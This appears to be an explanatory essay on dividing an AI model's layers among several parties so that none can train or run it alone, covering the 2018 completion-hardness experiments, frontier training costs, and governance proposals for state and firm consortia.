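# Dividing an expensive AI model between parties: when shared custody is worth its security risk

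## What it means to divide a model between parties

Model splitting lets several parties govern one AI model jointly by giving each a different part, so that they can train or run the model only together. Suppose two governments each pay half of a billion-dollar training run and sign a treaty that neither may use the model alone. If the finished model sits on one government's computers, that government can break the treaty whenever it likes. If each government holds only its own part, a government that wants to use the model alone must first rebuild the missing part. Martic and colleagues (2018) proposed model splitting in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, and concluded that it might be feasible in some settings where training is very expensive.

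### Weights, layers and passes

A neural network is a long calculation, and its weights (or parameters) are the numbers in it that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them. Anyone who holds all the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals. Each layer of the calculation takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its own weights and passes a new list, called activations, to the next layer. A forward pass runs an input through all the layers to produce an output.

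Training adds a backward pass. The training program compares the output with the desired answer and measures the error as one number, the loss. It then works from the last layer back to the first and calculates, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. These rates of change are the gradients. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process for each batch of data.

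Most large networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's output to its input, so each layer adds to a running sum instead of replacing it. Some of the signal can therefore get past a missing layer, which affects how much a party loses by not having that layer.

Now cut the layers into S consecutive blocks, called stages. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, write the whole model as a chain:

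F(X₀) = f_S ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁(X₀), where X_i = f_i(X_{i−1}; θ_i)

Here X₀ is the input, θ_i denotes the weights of stage i, and X_i the activations it passes on. To compute stage i, a machine needs θ_i and the activations from the stage before. It does not need anyone else's weights, so the model can be split between parties.

Engineers already divide models like this because a large model does not fit in the memory of one chip. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give the example of Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 chips using several kinds of division at once. Meta owned the whole run, but the governance question arises when different parties own the machines that hold different stages.

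### The exchange between Alice and Bob

Martic and colleagues explain the procedure with two parties, Alice and Bob. Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. One step of training goes as follows.

1. Alice runs a batch of training examples through her layer.
2. She sends the resulting activations, X₁, to Bob.
3. Bob runs them through the remaining layers and computes the loss, L.
4. Bob works backwards through his own layers, updates his weights, and sends Alice the gradient of the loss with respect to her activations, ∂L/∂X₁.
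5. Alice uses that gradient to work out the gradients for her own weights, and updates them.

The last step works because of the chain rule, ∂L/∂θ₁ = ∂L/∂X₁ · ∂X₁/∂θ₁. Bob supplies the first factor, and Alice can compute the second from her own layer. Neither sends the other any weights, but every forward and backward pass needs both of them, so either can halt the training by refusing to take part.

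The exchange does not hide the training data, and the 2018 analysis does not depend on hiding it. The analysis poses the problem of model completion, in which a party has some of the trained weights and the entire training set (or, for a game-playing agent, a simulator of the game). The question is how much training would restore the model's original performance.

When the parties only run the model, they skip steps 4 and 5 and the loss calculation in step 3. Alice sends activations and Bob produces the output. Because the weights no longer change, a copy of either party's share stays usable. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, with a forward pass for each, so Bob has to send every token back to Alice before the next one can begin. A page of text takes several hundred rounds, and Alice can refuse at each. Bob receives the answer, and Alice sees it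 only if the protocol requires him to return it.

### Shared governance, and four arrangements that resemble splitting

Splitting a model is one way to achieve shared model governance, in which the parties can train or run a model only if all of them, or a set number of them, agree. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) discuss this as "collective governance" in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. They have in mind groups that pooled data, computing power or talent to make a model, and firms that share control with an outside body to prove that they comply with a rule. They treat it as a case of "flow governance", their term for the condition that everyone with a stake in some information has a guarantee about how others will use it. They compare it to a safety-deposit box that needs several keys. They want technology to help limit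 unauthorised use, rather than relying on legal penalties alone.

Several better-known arrangements sound like splitting a model but give different guarantees. Federated learning is probably the most likely to cause confusion. In it, several sites train one model on their own data and share weights so that the raw data can stay where it is. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes how three US national laboratories used this method to continue training Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters, with a central server combining their work. But in ordinary federated learning, every party holds a full copy of the model and can take it. Long and colleagues say that federated learning protects the data, whereas they want to protect the weights from the people who train them.

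There is at least one partial exception. *FoMoE* (Sani, Cao and colleagues, 2026) notes that DiLoCo and Photon, two methods for training one model across distant sites, need a full copy at each site, and it proposes a design that does not. The design applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many alternative blocks ("experts") and only a few of them process any given token. Each site holds some of the experts and a copy of everything else, including the attention weights and the embeddings that turn tokens into numbers. The part that can be divided makes up about 20 per cent of the weights in a model with 150 million parameters and over 60 per cent in one with 26 billion. The design is meant to save memory and bandwidth, and one version periodically reshuffles the experts among the sites, which would undermine any attempt to keep them apart.

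Split learning comes much closer, since it uses the same exchange as Alice and Bob. In *Split learning for health* (2018), Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues had hospitals run patient data through the first few layers, up to a "cut layer", and send only the activations to a server, which returned gradients, so the hospitals never had to show anyone their scans. In a variant, the hospital also keeps the last layers, so that the diagnoses stay private too. Letting Alice hold both ends in this way would also fix the imbalance between her and Bob. Split learning is now an active field for language models, and *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents it as a way for organisations with little computing power to adapt large models safely.

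Split learning cuts the model for a different reason, and therefore in a different place. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the participant's portion as lightweight, with the server doing most of the work. In an image-recognition comparison with 100 clients, Vepakomma and colleagues report that each client did 0.15 units of computation under split learning and 29.4 under federated learning, about 200 times as much. Designers choose such a cut to reduce the client's work and hide the data. They did not have to consider whether the server could cheaply rebuild the client's few layers and continue without the client, but that is the main question for shared governance.

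A third related arrangement is a contract or board vote that governs weights kept in one place. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, describes an unusually concrete version. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes in a joint project. A simple majority would settle most matters, but decisions such as deployment would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. These rules are sensible, but whoever controls the computers could ignore them.

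To address this difficulty, the same note proposes encrypting the weights, if that proves feasible, and distributing the parts so that decryption requires two-thirds of the founding members. The stated purpose is to guard against the United States taking over the data centres. With the nine founders in the draft treaty, six would have to agree. This differs from model splitting, in which each party computes with its own part where it is stored, and the parties never assemble the whole model in order to use it. The parts of an encrypted file, or of its key, do no computing, so the six must combine them before anyone can use the model. A complete, readable copy then exists on some machine, unless special hardware conceals it from the machine's owner.

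### Where to cut

Alice and Bob split the model between layers. Two parties can also split every layer, so that each holds, say, half of its units. Engineers call the first method pipeline parallelism and the second tensor parallelism, and they often use both in data centres.

Martic and colleagues expected a cut through every layer to be easy to undo, by analogy with a training technique called dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, often as many as half, so that the network learns not to rely on any particular one. A party with half of every layer has something much like a network during one of those steps, a damaged model that still does something useful and that a little retraining may well repair. A party that lacks whole layers is missing entire steps of the calculation. The analogy is weaker for networks trained without dropout,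 because they have not been trained to work with units missing, but I would be surprised if it were badly wrong.

The mixture-of-experts design gives the argument some support. When a token would go to an expert that a site does not have, Sani and colleagues skip that expert and continue training, and in their controlled tests the model's accuracy held up. Each site therefore trains a partial model that has to work without the missing experts. This saves bandwidth, but it makes dividing the model a weaker way to stop one party from using it alone.

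Cutting through the layers is also less practical, because the parties would have to exchange partial results inside every layer. Avraham and colleagues explain that data centres confine this traffic to their fastest links, within a single machine. If the model is divided into stages instead, each party communicates only with its neighbours.

### What a share gives its holder

A share can give its holder a veto, meaning the others cannot use the model unless the holder takes part. It can also assure the holder that nobody else has the whole model. In the story of Alice and Bob, a share tends to provide both, but it can provide one without the other.

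The training run that Avraham and colleagues describe gave its participants some assurance but no veto. Their company, Pluralis Research, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days on 330 machines that outside contributors connected over the internet. The model was split into seven stages, and each contributor's machine held one. Many machines held the same stage so that the run could survive failures, and it continued through 607 departures. A contributor who objected to the model could leave, but this would hardly affect the run. The assurance was also weaker against Pluralis than against other contributors, because Pluralis hosted the service that saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights.

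By contrast, the kill switches in Forethought's proposal would let the leaders of every founding member shut down the project's data centres. The switches would give them a veto over those buildings but would not help them detect whether someone had copied the weights.

Splitting a model gives the parties little assurance if one of them has ever held all the trained weights. This is because of what Bluemke and colleagues call the copy problem, which is that once a party has a piece of information, nothing technical stops it from keeping a copy or passing one on. If Alice trains a whole model and then gives Bob the last twenty layers, Bob gains very little, because he cannot check that she deleted her copy of them. The parties therefore have to split the model before training, while the weights are still random and worthless, and keep it split from then on. A model that one company already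 holds is a poor candidate.

Giving each party a veto also makes the model easier to lose. If Bob's share is destroyed in a fire, Alice can no longer run the model. Suppose three parties want any two of them to be able to run it. They can cut the model into three stages and give each party two, so that every pair has the full set. The shares then overlap, which strict splitting rules out. This arrangement protects the parties against a lost share or one partner who refuses to cooperate, but it protects them less against a partner who leaves, because that partner lacks only one-third of the model instead of the two-thirds they would lack with one stage each.

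### Four premises

The 2018 conclusion was that splitting a model might be feasible where training is very expensive. This holds only if four conditions are met.

1. Rebuilding the model from one share costs a large part of the original training. Martic and colleagues measured this cost as a fraction of the training cost, here called completion hardness. At 0 the missing part comes free, and at 1 the share is worthless and its holder might as well start again. They took their measurements on image classifiers and game-playing agents, far smaller than the models that anyone would now want to govern jointly.

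2. No cheaper route to the whole model exists. A partner could steal the other share, bribe an employee who has access to it, or train an imitation on the joint model's answers, which is known as distillation. Long and colleagues have a measure that allows for routes other than retraining, the excludability ratio: the compute that an insider needs to obtain an equivalent model, including what it spends on taking part, divided by the compute that trained the original. A completion hardness of 0.9 is little comfort if some other route brings this ratio down to 0.01.

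3. Methods with stronger guarantees cost too much. Secure multiparty computation lets parties compute on values that none of them can see, and homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted. Either would keep the weights secret without any bet on the price of retraining. Martic and colleagues ruled both out for training large networks because of the computation and communication they add. Should those overheads fall far enough, or some other strong method become cheap, there would be little reason to accept the weaker protection of splitting.

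4. Rebuilding costs more than a partner gains by leaving, for as long as the model matters. If h is the completion hardness, T the cost of training and G the gain from having the model alone, the condition is hT > G. With a training cost of $1 billion and a hardness of 0.4, the barrier is $400 million, which may deter a company and would not deter a government that expects a military advantage. High training costs help less than they seem to, because people spend a billion dollars on models that they expect to be worth more than that, so G tends to rise along with T. And T is the price of repeating the training today. As chips and training methods improve, that price falls, and a split that was safe in the year of training can become unsafe while the model is still in use.

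## Who would pool the cost of a model, and why they would not trust one holder

Dividing a model makes sense only for parties that pay for it together, since a party that pays for the whole model can keep it. Parties usually pay together because the model is expensive. The model's cost also helps determine whether it stays divided, because it determines how much a partner would have to spend to rebuild the part it lacks.

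### What a frontier model costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI costs and hardware, estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, cost about $480 million to train. The estimate covers electricity and the training run's share of the hardware cost, but not staff. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) multiplies this figure by 2.4 each year, the rate at which the cost of the largest runs grew between 2016 and 2024, and projects costs of about $1.15 billion for 2026, $2.8 billion for 2027 and $6.6 billion for 2028.

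Outsiders cannot easily tell whether 2026 has kept to that path. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had predicted runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by then. But Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive run on the chart cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That is roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, or about a doubling each year. The true record may well be higher, because the data leave out many models and a company that has spent $2 billion on a run has no duty to announce it.

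The machines cost far more than any one run on them. Abecassis and colleagues put the price of the hardware xAI used to train Grok 3 at $3 billion, and project that the leading cluster of 2028 will cost $20.6 billion. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. A party without such machines can rent them only if their owners are willing, so the need for chips may lead parties to join together even when each could afford the run itself.

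Companies also spend heavily before the final run begins. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only 9.6 per cent going to the final runs of the models it released. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The paper puts the share of final runs at 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. The sample is small and the margins of error are wide, but the estimated share was below a quarter at all three companies.

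More recent figures are available for Anthropic, which filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and the company's own use of its models, about five times as much as a year before. Epoch AI reports that the total bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its computing between training and research. If its final training runs took the same proportion as at the other three companies, they would have cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in six months for all its models together, but this is only a guess because the other companies' figures are from earlier years.

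Staff costs are even less clear. In 2024 Epoch AI attributed 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a model to research staff, 47 to 67 per cent to hardware and the small remainder to energy. Epoch AI cannot separate Anthropic's current staff costs from its other spending. Outsiders therefore know roughly what the leading companies spend in total, but not what any of their current models cost to train.

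Model splitting divides the weights, which come out of the final training run. The experiments produce knowledge of what works, and partners who build a model together will probably all acquire it, so a partner that leaves does not have to repeat them. Take a joint project with OpenAI's proportions in 2024, about $5 billion of research computing and $0.5 billion of final runs, and treat those runs as a single model. If completion hardness is 0.4, rebuilding the model from one share costs $200 million, which is 4 per cent of what the partners spent. Martic and colleagues' conclusion depends on training being expensive, but the relevant expense is the final run, which costs much less than the sums reported in the news.

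### Groups of states

Forethought's plan for an international AGI project shows what states might want from shared custody. It is based on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network and gave each member votes according to its investment. The founders would be the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence) and four countries important to the chip supply (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany).

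The nine founders would all pay in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent together. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agree to stop training frontier models of their own, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Companies could buy shares but would not get votes. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

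Forethought's note lists cost-sharing among the reasons for the United States to join. Separately, the note's author expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and thinks it might be politically difficult to put so much into a single project. That figure is far above the other projections. At the growth rate in Abecassis and colleagues' estimates, the cost would be less than $40 billion in 2030. The United States could pay that alone, but it would find it harder to replace the Dutch machines, Japanese materials and Korean memory that advanced chips depend on. A secure supply of chips is another reason on the note's list.

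The United States would be the party most able to seize the model, because half of the project's data centres would be on its territory. The note's author worries that it might take full control of them once AGI exists. Its majority of the votes would decide routine matters, but major decisions would require two-thirds, to constrain it on matters such as the choice of company, the values the model is trained to follow, and when to deploy the model or release its weights. The kill switches and encrypted weights are safeguards in case it ignores the vote.

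The draft treaty at the end of the note leaves out some of these protections. It keeps the two-thirds vote requirement but no longer requires the founders' consent, so the United States could in principle pass a major decision with the support of later investors and none of the other founders. It also omits the encryption and kill switches that the proposal's summary includes.

The rule for decrypting the weights has the opposite problem. If two-thirds of the founders can unlock the model and each holds one part of the key, any six of the eight smaller founders could unlock it without the United States, despite owning less than 15 per cent of the project. The United States would be unlikely to accept that. It could ask for enough parts of the key to make its consent necessary. The other founders would then have to decide how many parts they could give it without letting it unlock the model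 with only one or two allies.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* presents its ideas as tentative work in progress, and the author does not plan to continue this line of research. In the footnotes to the newsletter edition, the author concedes that the United States might not accept shared kill switches. As a fallback, the author suggests that each founder own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy its own chips if it believes the others have broken the agreement. The author has also become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

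Model splitting would fit the same political plan. The members already intend to spread the data centres among themselves, so each country could host a different block of layers. An American government that seized the buildings on its own soil would then get only half of the model. It might be able to afford to rebuild the other half, but it could not use the model alone until it had done so, which would give the other members some time to respond.

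In a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership without the United States or China. Its members would be what they call "bridge powers", countries with researchers, data and some computing capacity, but too little capacity to keep up alone. By their count, the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 members had 79,000 combined. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, and they see facilities like these as the base for a joint effort.

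The members would contribute money, computing time, data or staff. The memo does not propose how the weights should be held. A note leaves the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them through a central body, release them openly or combine these options, and the memo assumes licensing for illustration. It also mentions training across borders, and cites work between France and the University of Bristol on federated learning, which lets each national computing centre keep control of its own data and machines. However, ordinary federated learning gives every site a full copy of the model. That might suit partners who all intend to keep one, but they would have no control over what the others did with theirs.

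The omission is surprising because the memo clearly identifies the danger when the holder is an outsider. It advises the partnership against renting computers from foreign companies, since the owner of a machine could tamper with the model or cut off access. But it also calls for "a few core facilities", fewer than the number of member states, and a country hosting one would have the same physical power over the model as a foreign provider. The proposal may rely on politics to restrain the host. The memo argues that a group of states with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold a technology. That is plausible while the partnership lasts, but dividing the weights is meant for when it breaks down.

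### Consortia of firms

Firms could share a model for the same reasons. Suppose four carmakers pay for a driving model, and one of them runs it in its own data centre. That firm could secretly use the model for its own project, or a rival could buy the firm and get the model too. If each carmaker held one stage of the model instead, neither the firm nor its new owner would have a working model without the other three.

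There is no well-known case of firms holding a commercial model in this way. The closest is the Pluralis run, but a single company organised the training and hosted the saved copies of the weights.

The largest partnerships in the industry use contracts and shares instead of dividing the model, and these seem to be enough even where the partners have good reason to be wary of each other. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes how Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Both companies, along with Microsoft, also sell it computing power, resell its model Claude and compete with it, so Anthropic depends on its competitors' machines. The investors have put in a great deal of money without controlling the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and that its founders will largely keep control through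 a special class of share.

If a cloud company copied Claude and sold it under another name, somebody would probably notice. The company would face a lawsuit in a court that could make it pay, and its other customers would worry about their own secrets. A firm that used a stolen model only inside its own laboratories would be harder to catch. Abecassis and colleagues note that AI developers protect their work mainly as trade secrets, because a patent would require them to publish it. A court can award damages for a stolen secret, but it cannot make the information secret again, and it has limited power over a copy that nobody can find. A divided model would be most useful to firms when a breach would be hard to detect, or when a partner is in a country whose courts they do not trust.

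The richest developers have less need of partners. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash in hand at $131 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses the company as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on the growth of frontier computing. Anthropic now plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing and to set up its own data centres (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). A company that can raise money on this scale can sell shares to investors and keep every layer of the model. Consortium members are more likely to be less wealthy firms, which cannot raise a billion dollars alone and do not want to depend on a competitor.

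### An open pool of contributors

Anyone with suitable hardware can offer it to an open pool, and may never be identified. Long and colleagues have this setting in mind, and it gives the clearest economic reason to prevent copying. Contributors supply machines and electricity, and expect a share of the income when the finished model goes on sale. Any of them might try to copy it. One contributor can pose as many, or leave and come back under a new name to work on a different stage.

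The argument rests on an old problem in economics, called appropriability: the producer of something new has to capture enough of its value to cover the cost of making it. Let T be the cost of training, p the price of one unit of use, c the cost of the computing that delivers it, and Q the number of units that customers buy over the model's life. The pool recovers its costs only if

(p − c)Q ≥ T

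Suppose one contributor obtains a full copy. That contributor has paid for a small part of T at most, so selling at any price above c makes a profit, and the pool has to match the lower price. If several people have copies, competition drives p down towards c, the left-hand side falls towards zero, and nobody recovers T. Contributors who expect this will not lend their machines. Long and colleagues therefore require the model to be excludable, meaning that people can use it only through the pool, which can then charge for access and share the revenue. The code and training data can stay open, because anyone starting from them still has to pay T.

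Anthropic's accounts show how wide the gap between p and c can be. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware, so about 85 cents of every dollar remained to pay for everything else, including training new models. Someone with a stolen copy of such a model and equally efficient machines could charge a fifth of the price and still cover the cost of running it. The temptation is obvious, although the seller would have to find customers and would fall behind when the next version came out.

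A pool that depends on income from its model, as any large pool of strangers probably must, needs a way to recoup the cost of training. Long and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that joint training without one is "economically infeasible at large scales", because some funders don't need the income. Meta was able to give away the weights of its Llama models, which were expensive to train, because it earns its money elsewhere. A government or a charity could also pay for an open pool, and would not mind if people copied the result.

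It is less clear how much protection such a pool needs. Long and colleagues suggest that a copy is very likely out of reach for any attacker or group of attackers if producing it takes more than a tenth of the original computing. For a run the size of Grok 4's, a tenth costs $48 million. But many companies have that much money, and one that expected to sell access at margins close to Anthropic's could consider it a bargain.

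### Sharing ownership without dividing the weights

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks partners could get most of what they need from ordinary share ownership, without the physical hold on the model assumed so far. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies develop AGI, that people and governments around the world buy their shares, and that the home government (in his main example, the United States) regulates the companies and promises not to seize them. Different classes of share could carry different numbers of votes, and each country's holding could be capped, perhaps at 20 per cent.

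Bostrom trusts this arrangement mainly because property law is old and many powerful people depend on it. A new treaty organisation would have to earn that trust from scratch, perhaps in a few years. If politicians, pension funds and wealthy families in many countries own shares in the company, they have an interest in stopping a government from confiscating it. Bostrom compares this to multinationals taking on prominent local families as co-investors when they build in countries with weak courts. The scheme would also be quick to set up because it is close to what already exists, and private investors could supply money that governments might struggle to find.

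Bostrom concedes that an AGI company could be more exposed to nationalisation than a weapons maker, because it might earn enormous profits while employing few people and taking the blame for lost jobs. He also accepts that some countries might prefer an Intelsat-style body, which would seem more legitimate to them and would not send most of the tax revenue to the United States, and that rival states would probably keep building their own models, though perhaps with less urgency. But he insists on a comparison with realistic alternatives, and argues that a national American project would exclude almost 96 per cent of the world's population from ownership.

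An appendix adds technical measures in case the promises are broken. In one, several countries each hold a key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which keep running as long as enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a threshold of four messages, five countries could stop sending them without any effect, but if a sixth stopped too, the data centres would shut down. No single country would have a veto, which may make this easier for the United States to accept than Forethought's switches.

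Another measure is to keep some of the company's assets abroad, including model weights, so that its home government cannot confiscate everything. This works well for data centres, since each one is in a single country, but badly for weights. If the company also keeps a full copy of the weights at home, the government can seize that copy and does not need the other. If the only copy is abroad, the host country can seize it instead. Model splitting, with some layers kept abroad and the rest at home, would avoid both problems. Bostrom does not propose it, but his scheme would have room for it.

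Many partners would be content with access alone, without even a share of the model. A hospital system that wants a model to read scans can pay for access and has no reason to hold part of the model itself. If the supplier raises the price or closes the service, the hospital can move to another supplier or to a model with open weights, which Abecassis and colleagues describe as between three months and more than half a year behind the best. They object that this arrangement is not good enough for defence planning or critical infrastructure, where the supplier's government might cut off access in a crisis. Forethought's plan also separates access from shared control. Countries outside the project that stop training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access, while the founders would get votes and parts of the key.

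### Who needs a divided model

Partners have reason to divide a model only if they need each other's money or chips and cannot rely on courts or contracts to stop one of them from taking it. A party that can build the model alone will do so and keep it, and partners who can rely on the law have a much cheaper option in a lawsuit or a shareholders' agreement than in running one model across several countries.

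Most partnerships between firms fail the second condition, and the richest firms fail the first as well. The open pool meets both, because no contributor could pay for the run alone and contributors cannot sue people they cannot identify. Forethought's project meets the second, because no court could force the American government to give back a model. Whether it meets the first depends on how much the United States needs its allies' part of the chip supply.

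Among states, the bridge powers are the best fit for shared custody. None of them could easily sustain a frontier programme alone. Members of the European Union share a court, but a partnership that also included Japan, Canada or South Korea would have no comparable authority over the country that hosted the machines. Abecassis and colleagues leave custody of the weights for the founders to settle, but the founders would have to settle it before training, because any split has to be in place by then.

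## How hard it is to rebuild a missing part: the 2018 experiments

A partner that leaves has its own share of the trained weights and must rebuild the rest. In 2018 Martic and colleagues measured how much retraining this takes, using image classifiers and game-playing agents. It took roughly 40 per cent of the original training for the classifiers, and a much larger share for some parts of the agents. These figures depend a good deal on how the networks were retrained.

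### The definition

In slightly simplified notation, Martic and colleagues define completion hardness as

h(α) = min_R C_R(α) / C₀(α)

Here α is the performance the partner wants from the rebuilt model, as a fraction of the original's, so α = 0.9 means 90 per cent as good. C₀(α) is the average cost of reaching that level in the original training run, which starts from random weights. R is any retraining procedure that starts from the partner's share, and C_R(α) is the average cost of reaching the same level with it. The minimum is taken over R because a sensible partner would use the cheapest procedure.

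Suppose the original model needed 100,000 training steps to reach full performance, and a partner that lacks one layer can restore that performance in 40,000. The completion hardness is then 40,000/100,000, or 0.4.

The value cannot be below 0, because training never has a negative cost, or above 1, because the partner can always discard its share and repeat the original run, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. A particular procedure may have a ratio above 1, or never reach the target, but that does not affect the minimum.

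The experiments measure the effort of rebuilding in training steps, which are only a rough guide to the money, time or computation needed. A partner that needs to retrain only the last layer, for instance, can run the training data through the other layers once, save the results and skip most of the computation from then on. Its 40,000 steps would take far less computation than 40,000 steps of the original run.

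A partner that accepts a worse model never pays more for training, but the hardness can still rise, because α affects both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the original run in the example reached 90 per cent of its final performance after 20,000 steps, and the partner can get there in 10,000. Hardness at α = 0.9 is then 0.5, higher than the 0.4 at full performance, although the partner does only a quarter of the training it would need for full performance. The partner's cost is the hardness multiplied by the original cost of reaching the same level. Here that is the cost of 10,000 steps, a tenth of the full training cost. Multiplying 0.5 by the full cost would overestimate the barrier fivefold.

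### What the partner has, and what it can try

Martic and colleagues assume an adversary who has everything except the other party's weights: the training set or simulator, the training code, the settings and the design of the whole network, including the shape of the missing layers. This assumption is sensible for partners who built a model together, because each will have seen most of these things. A partner that never had the data would find rebuilding harder.

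The 2018 experiments tested four retraining procedures. The simplest is joint retraining, in which the partner fills the missing layers with random numbers and then trains the whole network on the original task, so that the old layers can adjust to the new ones. In frozen retraining, the partner keeps its own weights fixed and trains only the new layers. This protects the trained weights from damage in the early steps, when the new layers' output is still useless, but the new layers then have more to learn, because they must produce numbers that the old layers can already use. The other two procedures are variants that also change how the partner sets up the missing part, for instance by making it larger than the original, since spare capacity often makes a network easier to train.

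None of this uses the activations the parties sent each other during training. A partner that had saved them would have examples of what the missing layers should produce, and could train replacements to match.

The definition takes the minimum over every possible procedure, and nobody can try them all, so any measured figure is an upper bound. For a given network and missing layer, later discoveries such as a better retraining method can only lower that figure.

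### The experiments and their results

The two image classifiers were AlexNet and ResNet50, both trained on ImageNet, a set of over a million labelled photographs. Only ResNet50 has skip connections. The agents were A3C and Rainbow, which learned to play Atari video games, and IMPALA, which learned tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional worlds. In each case the experimenters trained a network, discarded one layer or block of layers, retrained, and counted the steps until performance returned. They repeated the runs with 3 to 10 random seeds.

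The appendix to *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* gives the results layer by layer. These are the ones that matter most for a split:

| Network | Missing part | Condition | Completion hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Any one layer | Full performance | About 0.4 |
| AlexNet | Any one layer | 90 per cent of performance | 0.5 |
| ResNet50 | One block | Full performance | About 0.35 |
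| ResNet50 | One block | 90 per cent, best procedure | Mostly 0.02 to 0.15 |
| A3C | First layer | Joint retraining | About 0.9 |
| A3C | First layer | Other layers frozen | 0.68 |
| A3C | One of the upper layers | Best cases and worst | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Rainbow | One layer | Without the trained agent's stored experience | About 0.7 |
| Rainbow | One layer | With that experience | 0.4 to 0.5 |

Retraining only the new layer, with the others frozen, never fully restored either classifier's performance. It seems that a new layer can come close to doing what the old one did, but that recovering the last few points of accuracy requires the other layers to be retrained too.

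Anyone who wants to rely on a split should worry about the ResNet50 rows. A partner that wants full performance has to do about a third of the original training. If 90 per cent of that performance is enough, then for most missing blocks the partner needs less than a sixth of the steps the original took to reach that level, and for some blocks a fiftieth. Whether 90 per cent is enough depends on the use. A company selling access in a competitive market might find such a model worthless, but a government that needs to read satellite photographs quickly might find it adequate.

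### Size and position

Martic and colleagues concluded that the number of missing weights matters less than their type and position. The clearest evidence comes from A3C. Its first layer, which turns screen pixels into simple features, is very hard to replace. Its value head, the final layer that estimates how well the game is going, has a hardness of only 0.11. In the standard Atari network, both are small compared with the large middle layer, so their size cannot explain the difference.

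This means partners cannot divide a model fairly by counting weights. If two parties each hold half the weights, one may find its missing half much easier to replace than the other does. They would do better to test different cuts on a small version of the model first, then choose one that makes the missing parts about equally hard to replace.

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, also found that a layer's importance depends on its position. They reset one layer at a time in trained networks to the random values it had before training, then tested the network without retraining it. In a small network for reading handwritten digits, resetting the first layer ruined performance, while resetting any other layer did almost no harm. In VGG, a family of image classifiers without skip connections, the lower layers were again the sensitive ones. In ResNets, the sensitive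 blocks were spread through the network.

Their results also bear on how partners should start a joint training run. The digit reader still worked when Zhang and colleagues returned its later layers to their original starting values, but accuracy fell to the level of guessing when they used new random values instead. The trained layers had apparently come to depend on the particular random numbers that the run began with. If the partners generate all the starting weights from one shared seed, as engineers ordinarily do for convenience, each partner knows the starting values of the layers it lacks, which may help it rebuild them. Each partner should therefore draw its own starting values and keep them secret. This takes almost no effort, though nobody seems to have tested how much it would help in a large model.

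A network's performance with a layer missing is a poor guide to how long the repair will take. *PERP* (2023), a paper on pruning (deleting a network's less useful weights to make it smaller), notes that pruning can reduce a model's performance almost to chance, yet retraining restores it in far fewer steps than the same improvement would take from scratch. Pruning is less damaging than removing a layer, since it keeps the most useful weights throughout the network. Still, Alice should not conclude that the split is safe just because Bob's part produces gibberish without her layer.

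### Why skip connections help the rebuilder

Skip connections carry most of the signal past a block that is missing or full of random numbers. The layers above therefore still receive nearly the same input as in training, and retraining starts from a slightly damaged network. Without skip connections, those layers receive noise until the new layer has learned something.

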